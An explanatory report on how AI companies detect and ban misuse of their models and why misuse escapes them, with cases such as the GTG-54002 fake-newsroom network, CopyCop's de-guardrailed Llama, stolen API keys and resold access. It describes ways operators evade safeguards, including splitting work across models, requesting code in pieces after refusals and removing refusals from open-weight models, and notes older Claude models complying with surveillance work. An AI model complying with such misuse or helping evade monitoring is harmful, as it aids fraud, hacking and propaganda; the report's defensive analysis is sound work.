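# The limits of AI companies' misuse monitoring when misuse can move to other models

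## How does an AI company find and stop misuse of its own models?

Companies that run large AI models forbid some uses of them and employ people to catch users who break the rules. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish reports on the fraudsters, hackers and propagandists they have caught. A provider is a company that runs an AI model on its own or rented computers and sells or gives access to it. Provider-level monitoring is the provider's work to detect, investigate and ban misuse on its own service. It works only on requests that pass through the provider's computers, so it depends on how the user reaches the model.

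### Routes to a model

Most people use a model through a chat account on a website or in an app, and the provider's computers generate the replies. Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. A secret string of characters called an API key identifies the customer to bill. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and run software for the user, send requests to the provider in much the same way. In all three cases, the provider receives every request along with the account it came from.

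Large cloud companies also sell access to models that other firms have developed. Their customers sign up with and pay the cloud company, so the developer may know much less about who is using its model and may have to leave part of the monitoring to the cloud company. Anthropic, for instance, says it scans for child abuse images on its "first-party services", meaning the ones it runs itself.

A developer cannot monitor how people use its model once they download it and run it themselves. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that hold what it has learned. Claude is a closed model, which means its weights stay with Anthropic and users reach it only through a service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Some companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind,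 offer both kinds. A user who does not want to run an open-weight model can pay an inference host, a company that runs models made by others, and the host can then monitor use. Users can also self-host, which means running the downloaded model on computers they own, rent or have broken into. The developer then never receives their requests and has no account to close.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared AI models to helpers in the CBS News piece *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He said some companies control how you deal with the helper, while other helpers "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". That includes removing the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

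### From a suspicious request to a ban

AI companies start monitoring with software because there is too much traffic for staff to read. The simplest tool is hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, and 12,614 of them came from hash-matching. Another 2,018 came from a classifier, a program trained to sort content into categories, which can recognise images that are on no list. Malware and propaganda are mostly new each time, so providers rely on classifiers to detect them.

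Some classifiers block misuse as it happens. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive, and it sends work that both attackers and defenders do through a verification programme for security professionals, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). Providers detect much other misuse only later, when they look at the whole account. For example, a request to rewrite a news story is ordinary, but it becomes suspicious when someone hiding their location sends it thousands of times in a fixed format. OpenAI's investigators wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that they look at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

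Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of those patterns. Operators rotated accounts, registered with foreign phone numbers, and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They pasted the same instruction files almost word for word into hundreds of sessions. Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies gave themselves away more directly. They worked around Anthropic's block on access from Iran, then repeatedly named their institutions and job roles in conversations with Claude.

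Guru and colleagues devised a score from 0 to 100 to decide which accounts deserve attention. It adds together how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how bad the actual or possible consequences are. Conventional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. They would assign no risk to a user who has built working malware but has no known victim, even though a provider wants to find such users early. The drawback of adding is that the score ranks how worrying a case is but does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

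Human investigators on Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team then compare activity in an account with website registrations, social media posts and data from other companies to try to identify the organisation responsible. Leads also come from outside the company. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as the second pillar of the company's enforcement, alongside its own detection. A tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian-run radio propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

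Once the investigators are convinced that misuse took place, the provider bans the accounts and sometimes the whole organisation. It then writes new detection rules to find the same habits in other accounts. Anthropic did this after finding five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. Finally, the provider shares information that might help others, such as web addresses and account names, with social media platforms, other AI companies and, in serious cases, the authorities.

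### The scale of enforcement

By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, according to its report *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) put the total since February 2024 at over 40 networks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as ordinary Americans complaining about data centres and electricity bills or posted cartoons attacking US tariffs. Most of the posts that OpenAI identified drew little or no response.

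Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans, which rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 to 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals are a poor guide to malicious use because Anthropic does not break them down by reason. By July 2026 its list of grounds for a ban included using Claude from a country it does not serve, which the August 2025 version did not mention. The totals may therefore include people who only used a VPN to get access, as well as criminals. Anthropic accepted about 1,000 of 35,000 appeals (3%) in the first half of 2025 and 42,000 of 398,000 (nearly 11%) in the first half of 2026. This suggests that its bans now affect more innocent people, though only a small minority of banned users appeal.

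The most detailed figures on serious misuse come from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and logged 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. Most of the users, 574 (69%), had Claude help them prepare by building attack tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already broken into, and these scored well above average for risk. Four in five had worked through Claude Code.

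The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in what attackers ask for, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They chose these 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because their records were full enough to analyse, so the sample leaves out poorly documented cases as well as everyone Anthropic failed to catch. The sample is good evidence of what detected attackers do with Claude, but it cannot show how many attackers there are or what fraction of them a provider finds.

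### The fake newsrooms of GTG-54002

An AI provider's position helps most against influence operations. A social media company usually notices a campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas an AI provider may see the operators planning it and writing the material. Anthropic describes one such case, an operation it labels GTG-54002 (for Generative Threat Group, its internal tag for people it finds abusing AI).

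Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake local news sites and more than 250 other X accounts to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites' domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site looked like an independent local newsroom and had its own X account and fictitious reporters. The other X accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on the articles and shared them.

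The agency used Claude to write the articles. It required a fixed data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, so that its software could publish them automatically and the sites would rank higher in search results. Some articles were entirely invented. Others were real journalism that the operators had Claude rewrite with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). Because the sites followed no single political line, Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence to whoever paid, but it could not confirm who the customers were and found no sign that a government was directing the work.

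The timing of the articles exposed the network. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical pieces on the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. The sites also shared hosting behind a single deployment, which let investigators tie all 70 or so to one Claude account. Anthropic banned the account and the organisation and wrote detection rules based on the operation's habits. It also published the deployment's identifier and a sample of the sites so that other companies could act on them.

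The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic says it stepped in early, before the sites had found a real audience. It rated the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, a standard measure of how far an influence campaign spreads, because the content had appeared on several platforms but had not spread beyond the network's own accounts. "Early" must refer to the size of the audience, because the ban appears to have come at least eleven weeks after the articles of 11 September. Anthropic does not date the ban, but its report covers disruptions between December 2025 and August 2026.

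Hobab Watukalusu, who heads training and research at Soma Média Lab in Kinshasa, said in Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) that his fact-checking team had not recognised the operation's full extent before Anthropic disclosed it. The same article says the network's 318 stories about the DRC had a tangible effect on the region, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's low rating. But the journalists it quotes are describing disinformation about the DRC and Rwanda in general, and Watukalusu was wary of claiming cause and effect.

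### Accounts and operations

GTG-54002 was a convenient target because one account at one provider produced the articles for the whole network. But the ban removed only the agency's access to Claude. Anthropic had no power over the domains, the X accounts or the agency's client list, and a ban doesn't stop a customer from taking the same prompts to another company's model.

Other operators are harder to link to an account. One man in rural Bangladesh ran a fake-news pipeline by rotating through 29 Claude accounts. When Anthropic closed them, it said it expected him to open more. Hackers may use keys stolen from paying customers, or buy access from resellers who hide them among other users. Some operators do not depend on any one model. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI reported that operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. It has also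 noted that China's "cyber special operations" favour Chinese open-weight models running on local machines.

A ban closes an account, but whether it ends the operation depends on what else the operator can use, and some operators never needed an account. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, set up more than 300 sites in 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). That is over four times as many as GTG-54002. CopyCop generated its articles using self-hosted versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the refusals removed, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025). Because CopyCop ran the models itself, Meta had no requests to classify and no account to ban.

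## How much of an operation can one company see?

Many of the operations that AI companies report fall between GTG-54002, which depended on one Claude account, and CopyCop, which did not need one. The people running these operations use a monitored model for part of the work and do the rest elsewhere, so what a company learns depends on which part of the work goes through its model.

### What reaches the provider

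A provider has each request, any files the user uploaded and the model's reply. With a coding agent, it also receives the tool calls, which are the model's instructions to run a command or fetch a file, and usually their results. When someone uses the model for most of an operation, this record can be very full. Anthropic investigated a Russian espionage group that used Claude to plan attacks, build malware, run phishing campaigns and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The investigators identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

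Sometimes the provider receives both sides of a conversation. A Chinese-speaking operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in, so Anthropic received the targets' words as well as the operator's.

A company can also see plans users have not yet carried out. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. It linked the account to S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor, and found the work still at the pilot stage. Catching a plan this early lets a company act before anyone is hurt, but leaves it unsure what the harm would have been. Anthropic had to rely on a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories for an idea of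 what the later stages of S2T's work might involve.

Some users tell the model things that they hide from everyone else. One researcher used Claude to write quarterly progress reports for a national research programme on toxins, and asked it to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm. A government inspector reading the finished reports would not have known that anything was missing, but Anthropic could read the request for vagueness.

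### What stays out of view

Anthropic writes of influence campaigns, "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." After that, it depends on public research, press reports and data from other companies. In the Bangladeshi fake-news case, it could count at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories. It found matching videos on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but could not identify the channels that had published the full output. Dashboards on an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia showed millions of views for a senior official's account, but those figures came from the operators' own software and Anthropic could not check them.

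An AI company may also see only part of a hacking operation. Nimmo and colleagues described a Russian-speaking malware developer who asked ChatGPT for pieces of code after it refused to write malicious programs outright. They thought the developer probably assembled the pieces elsewhere, but they could not verify anything that happened off OpenAI's platform. Activity by a group of Korean-language accounts resembled a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had documented. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had produced the malware in that campaign and could not establish who the operators were.

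A provider can miss the start of an operation as well as the end. The Russian operator behind the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic came to Claude with finished templates and standing instructions, which suggested to Anthropic that most of the planning had happened offline. Anthropic learned of the operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, even though the operator was a regular customer. The operation had an unusually large audience, and Anthropic rated it in the fourth category of the Breakout Scale, two above GTG-54002, because a real FM station broadcast the material daily.

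It is even harder to tell who is using an account, because the name on it may belong to a reseller or to someone whose access was stolen. Anthropic investigated one account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and found that more than a dozen unrelated customers were using it. Together they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In other cases the company knows what a user did but can only guess for whom. It has "low confidence" that the operator recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and it never learned who ran a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

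Some services offer zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the content of requests. This leaves investigators little to read afterwards and no history in which to look for patterns. A platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude used such a service to hide the virologists' questions. Anthropic now says it needs data retention, among other things, to offer its models safely for advanced biology.

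### One operation, several models

A network of fake dating apps shows how little of a scheme one company may see through its own model. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 such apps, mainly for American users. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real people. The apps also used human workers, who made video calls to reassure suspicious users. A small model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap, and an image-editing model produced the profile pictures.

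The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot. No single conversation included the payments or the claim that every match was human. The company behind the small model would have had even less evidence, since it received requests for short, friendly replies. Anthropic worked out the scheme from evidence beyond the chats, including the studio's developer documents, and passed its findings to the other AI companies. Research has shown more generally that people can divide harmful work so that each part looks harmless.

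OpenAI has also found signs of operations combining its models with other companies'. Nimmo and colleagues banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with a hacking group known to security firms for targeting Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The operators used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and to fix their tools. They also asked it how they might use DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, to automate the whole process, from finding targets to writing an email for each. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. Stop News, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had banned before, returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator.

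According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, the operators in OpenAI's cases typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plan. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that this leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of what an operator is doing. OpenAI may therefore know what an operator intended to do but not whether they did it.

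The report also described an actor that two companies had caught separately. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation in 2024 and named it A2Z. Anthropic exposed an operation in 2025, and OpenAI connected the two only after reading Anthropic's account. Axios took this as a sign that the actor was using both companies' models, but the dates fit equally well with an actor who lost access to ChatGPT and moved to Claude. Neither company could tell from its own records which had happened.

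Attackers can also switch between models routinely. In September 2026 Google reported on two Chinese espionage groups, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). One used Google's Gemini to design an automated hacking framework, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. The other used a tool that let it choose between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex for writing attack scripts and phishing messages. Each company would have received only the requests that the group sent to it.

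AI companies can't see the part of an operation that runs on the operator's own machines. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to write software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses local models to write dossiers on individuals. Anthropic could study how the consultant built the platform, but it can't see whom the service now watches with it.

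All these examples come from operations in which at least one provider caught something, so they show that operators combine models but not how often. An operator who used a monitored model only for innocuous tasks and a local one for everything else would be unlikely to appear in any company's report.

### How Google found exploit_agent

Google has sources of evidence that a company offering only a model lacks. It owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a break-in, and its threat researchers track hacking groups across the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combined evidence from Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and the researchers' own work. That month Google disclosed what it believed to be the first AI-developed exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. According to TechNadu's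 *Google Detects First Potentially AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit*, Google did not think the attackers had used Gemini. If that is right, monitoring Gemini accounts would have missed the exploit.

In November 2026 Google reported that its researchers had found a system called exploit_agent, in which several AI agents divided up the work of attacking websites. It was on a staging server, a computer for preparing software before use, that the operator had left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system watched for security updates to popular web applications and compared the code before and after each one to find the flaw being fixed. It then wrote an attack on sites that had not yet updated and launched it without human approval. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole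 sequence. Two months earlier it had reported seeing no fully autonomous attacks.

The operator had connected exploit_agent to several frontier models and several local ones. The configuration file had a place for the API keys and a comment in Russian saying what they were for. The companies behind the frontier models would have received some of the requests, each under the account its key belonged to. Only someone with access to the server could see that the requests were part of one system and that local models were doing some of the work.

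The server also held data stolen from victims, and other evidence suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. But even this view had gaps. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google did not name the operator or say how many organisations were affected. Google also did not establish that an exploit written by the system had led to the thefts.

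The discovery also depended on the operator's failure to secure the server. Google had found another system the same way that summer, a dashboard managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Searching for exposed servers reaches operations that account monitoring can't, but it too works best against careless operators.

### Why published cases are not a sample

Nobody knows how many people misuse AI models, so we can't tell what share of them companies' reported cases represent. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, OpenAI's 40-odd networks and the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are a small part of the total. But his statement is an assumption, and it covers everyone from a spy agency automating its attacks to a fraudster correcting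 the grammar in an email.

The cases that surface tend to involve careless people. The man in Bangladesh named his program "fake_news_3.py". A French-speaking member of the ShinyHunters extortion group exposed the address of his own server and left login details where investigators could find them. One of the phishing operators that Nimmo and colleagues banned had reportedly registered for ChatGPT with an email address also used to send phishing messages. Carelessness makes an operation easier to find and attribute, so careless attackers should be more common in threat reports than among attackers in general.

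Anthropic makes much the same point about biology. It sees an openly stated wish to cause harm as a sign that the person is not very sophisticated, because capable actors can present dangerous work as ordinary research. Operators also learn what gives them away. One scam network asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes that many readers associate with AI writing.

Companies then choose which of their cases to publish. Anthropic says its case studies "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, which limits what anyone can conclude from the trends it reports. For example, it says that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the hacking operations it describes, instead of just answering questions, but those operations were selected for being unusual. The 832 accounts are a better guide to ordinary attackers, and most of those users were still building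 tools.

The biology section of the same report presents five worrying case studies alongside a sweep of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states. In the sweep, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reader who saw only the case studies would have a much darker picture of what these institutions do with Claude. The sweep is also a selected sample, because it could include only activity that Anthropic had linked to those institutions.

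Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people were using Claude to develop conventional weapons, a category absent from its earlier reports. More people may have started doing so, but a company also finds more cases of a given misuse once it assigns staff and builds classifiers to look for it.

### Misuse that Anthropic did not find

The hacking cases in Anthropic's report run from December 2025 to August 2026, and all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable, its strongest generally available model, or on Mythos, which is closed to the general public. It says Fable's safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Strong safeguards may have deterred attackers, but attackers may instead have been using other models, or Anthropic may have failed to notice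 them.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so attackers had less than three of the nine months to misuse it. Mythos has few users, and Anthropic controls who they are, so an absence of Mythos cases is weak evidence of what the public would do with it.

The best evidence for deterrence comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. Anthropic accuses it of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) and says Zhipu especially wanted to copy Fable's hacking skills. The safeguards degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu was collecting training data, not attacking anyone, but a hacker would have met similar obstacles.

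The same episode supports the second explanation, because Zhipu moved the work to models that would do it. When deterrence works this way, there could be a lot of hacking on other models even if Anthropic has no record of any on Fable. Anthropic can still catch people who switch down to Opus, but it has no record of what anyone sends to a competitor.

Other attackers may never have needed Fable. With the models they had, ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk data theft at an enterprise software company within hours. But a lack of interest can't explain every case, because some criminals clearly want the strongest models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

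The hardest explanation to rule out is that misuse went undetected. Older Claude models sometimes cooperated with forbidden work, and nothing stopped them. In one of three cases of surveillance by Chinese security agencies, Claude complied across many sessions. Fable's stricter classifiers should make misuse easier to notice, but anyone who got past them would probably be among the most careful operators, who are the least likely to turn up in an investigation.

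The evidence best fits a combination of the first two explanations, since both appear in the Zhipu case. Anthropic could test this by publishing how many hacking requests Fable blocked and what the same accounts did next. Many blocked requests followed by a move to Opus would point to safeguards, while few would suggest that attackers had gone elsewhere from the start. Neither result would rule out undetected misuse. To do that, investigators would need evidence from outside the company, such as another exposed server listing the models used.

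### Estimating the groups nobody caught

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. In principle, the ban lists of two AI companies could take the place of the two catches.

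Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A bans 200 malicious groups in a year and company B bans 150, and that 15 groups appear on both lists. Company A has caught 15 of B's 150 groups, or 10%. If B's list is a fair cross-section of all malicious groups, then A has caught about 10% of the total, and the total is

200 × 150 / 15 = 2,000.

The two lists together contain 335 different groups, because the 15 shared ones count once. About 1,665 groups, or five in six, would have escaped both companies. Because the overlap is only 15 groups, chance alone could put the estimated total anywhere from roughly 1,100 to 2,900.

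The calculation assumes that being caught by A makes a group no more or less likely to be caught by B. In practice, careless groups are easier for both companies to catch, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose 2,000 groups are careless and 8,000 are so careful that neither company ever detects them. If A catches 10% of the careless groups (200) and B catches 7.5% (150), about 15 will be on both lists by chance. The formula again gives 2,000, a fifth of the true 10,000, and it would give the same answer if there were 80,000 careful groups.

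Tips between companies have the same effect. Anthropic found the fake grassroots campaign in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about a banned actor who had returned to ChatGPT. Suppose 10 of the 15 shared groups were on B's list only because A had told B about them. Without those tips, B would have banned 140 groups, 5 of them also on A's list, and the estimate would be 200 × 140 / 5 = 5,600. Tips would help companies catch more groups, but they would also make the number still at large look smaller.

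Other errors make the estimate too high. Companies may fail to recognise that a group is on both lists because they give it different names and hold different clues about it, as with A2Z. If five more groups were really on both lists, the overlap would be 20 and the estimate would fall to 1,500. Groups that use only one company's model also shrink the overlap and raise the estimate. Companies could reduce the matching errors by pooling their lists, but they would still have to judge how much their detection methods overlap.

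Adjusting the lists cannot account for groups that only self-host, because the method assumes that every group has some chance of being caught, and a group that never sends a request to either company has none. The 2,000 in the example is therefore an estimate of only the groups that use monitored models. A hundred more self-hosting networks like CopyCop would not change it.

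## Where does misuse go when it leaves a monitored service?

People who lose an account with one AI company, or who never wanted one, have four other options. They can open an account with a rival provider, or use the same company's model through stolen access or a reseller. They can also pay an inference host to run an open-weight model for them, or run one themselves, as CopyCop did. In the first three cases, some company still receives every request, although it may not know who is sending them.

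### A rival provider

A rival provider can investigate and ban a user just as the old one could, but it doesn't have the user's history. If LKM Company, the agency behind GTG-54002, had taken its prompts to another AI company after Anthropic's ban, that company would have seen a new customer requesting local news articles in a fixed format. Unless it had read Anthropic's report, it would have had to detect the misuse from there on its own.

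It isn't always clear which company, if any, has the records. The Israeli news site ynet reported that Google found attackers widely using DeepSeek-Coder, a Chinese programming model, to write trojans (malware disguised as ordinary software). DeepSeek publishes that model's weights, so the attackers may have sent their requests to DeepSeek or to another company hosting the model, or they may have run it on their own computers.

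Some people who think they have left the monitored services are still using them. Criminals sell chatbots that supposedly run on independent models, but Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that one of these, Xanthorox, relied on commercial APIs. The companies behind those APIs therefore received the customers' requests, but under whatever accounts the sellers were using.

### Stolen access and resellers

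An API key works for anyone who has it. The provider records each request under the key's owner, so a thief using a law firm's key appears in the provider's records as the law firm. Chat accounts have a similar weakness. Malware can copy a session token, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in, from an infected computer. Someone who reuses the token can often get into the account without a password, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*.

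Anthropic says a thief gains keys to sell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity points to the legitimate owner. The computing matters because the cost of premium models and powerful computers is one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, according to Google researchers cited by Help Net Security.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 ran a campaign entirely on stolen keys for a month, attacking European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist collected keys that their owners had accidentally left in publicly available software packages, then rotated requests among them to blend in with the owners' traffic. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included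 people's political opinions.

Other criminals took keys from the companies they were already attacking. Affiliates of ShinyHunters (GTG-50014) stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies (GTG-50020) first broke into one AI vendor's testing system, which held keys for several providers' models. The group then switched automatically from its own keys to the vendor's and kept attacking both the vendor and unrelated targets.

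The stolen keys hid the attackers' identities but not their requests. Anthropic had requests from all three campaigns and could reconstruct much of what the attackers did. Still, an intruder's requests are harder to pick out among a customer's ordinary work, especially if the customer is a software company that does its own security testing. Banning the account would also punish the victim, so the provider or the customer has to cancel the key instead. An attacker with a stock of keys then moves on to the next. GTG-50020 had keys from several providers, so no single provider could have cancelled them all.

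Many thieves sell stolen AI access instead of using it. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted in May 2026 that misusers were looking for anonymous access to premium models. By November it had found that some groups break into companies while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen access and resell it. One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026). A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250.

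One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night charges $60 a month, so it would need more than 16,000 subscribers to cover that bill with one month's fees. This supports Google's view that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. Jet Night has announced several outages on Telegram, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys.

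Victims can therefore interrupt these services, but they may not find out until the bill has grown. Google's Mandiant unit handled several such cases in 2026, in finance, retail, technology and transport. In some of them, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. In several cases the company's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on, so its staff had little reason to be watching them.

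AI companies also look for this kind of abuse, and sellers have adapted. Google found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Some offer "guaranteed access", replacing an account for free if the AI company bans it, so a ban interrupts their customers only briefly.

Prices for stolen accounts more than doubled in 2026 as demand grew, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a German summary of Google's findings. This is some evidence that criminals still want closed models even though they could download open-weight ones for free. But a shortage of stolen accounts would also raise prices, so the increase may partly reflect better enforcement.

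Some resellers break the provider's terms by sharing accounts they opened themselves, rather than using stolen ones. The provider then sees one customer with an odd mixture of interests, as with the shared account that produced the orthopoxvirus grant application. A mixer with a pool of stolen keys can instead spread one person's requests across the records of many innocent companies.

People who buy access through resellers may not get the model they paid for. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. If someone banned by Anthropic had turned to GTG-50021, Anthropic would not have received their requests, even though they would have believed they were using Claude.

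In most of these arrangements, only the reseller can match each request to the person who sent it. Criminal services keep customer records, which sometimes leak. A breach of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription details of about 19,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*.

### An inference host

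Inference hosts can monitor for misuse in much the same way as closed-model providers, but less is public about how often they do. The best-known threat reports come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they mostly describe misuse of those companies' own models.

A ban by a host of open-weight models is also easier to get around, because the banned user can switch to another host that offers the same model. Someone banned by Anthropic loses access to Claude unless they find another way in.

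Companies that host open-weight models have the same problem with stolen access as other providers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes criminals harvesting API keys for Groq and Hugging Face, which both host such models, alongside keys for Anthropic and OpenAI. Criminals can use these keys to access the models without registering, and if they have enough keys, they can continue after a company revokes some.

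Resellers also sell access to open-weight models. One, CloseRouter, advertised Zhipu's GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens (the word fragments AI companies bill by), about 95% below the official API price of $1.12. An honest host can undercut the developer because the weights are free, but it still has to pay for computers, and efficiency alone can't easily explain a discount that large. CloseRouter may have been using stolen access, or selling a cheaper model under GLM's name, as GTG-50021 did with Claude's.

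### Self-hosting

When a user self-hosts a model, what outsiders can see depends on whose computer runs it. If it is the user's own, there may be nothing to see, and the computer doesn't have to be expensive. *Small models, big threats* (2026) looks at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which cheap hardware can increasingly run if they are first compressed by storing each weight less precisely. If the user rents a server, the cloud company knows who is paying and how heavily the machine is used, but not normally what the user asks the model. If the user has broken into the server, the victim has the logs and is billed for the usage.

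Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, tried to measure self-hosting by searching the internet for machines running Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run downloaded models. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of about 175,000 machines in 130 countries, according to *Silent Brothers* by SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm. A core of 23,000 machines produced most of the activity. Nearly half of all the machines had models that could use tools, meaning they could run code or operate other software as well as write text.

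The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instruction an operator gives a model before anyone uses it, for about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harm such as hacking, fraud or the theft of personal data, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. That is just under 2% of all the models observed, and nobody knows whether the prompts they couldn't read were better or worse. They also found hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed a model's guardrails.

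A system prompt is only a rough guide to how people use a model. Someone writing horror stories may instruct the model to ignore safety rules, and a fraudster may use a bland prompt or none.

The study's larger limitation is that a scan can reach only machines that are open to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is running on, as TechInformed pointed out, so scanners can find it only where someone has changed that setting. The count leaves out people who run a model privately on a laptop, as careful criminals have good reason to do. The study shows that a lot of computing power is open to abuse, but not how many criminals run their own models, and the 7.5% may not apply to private machines.

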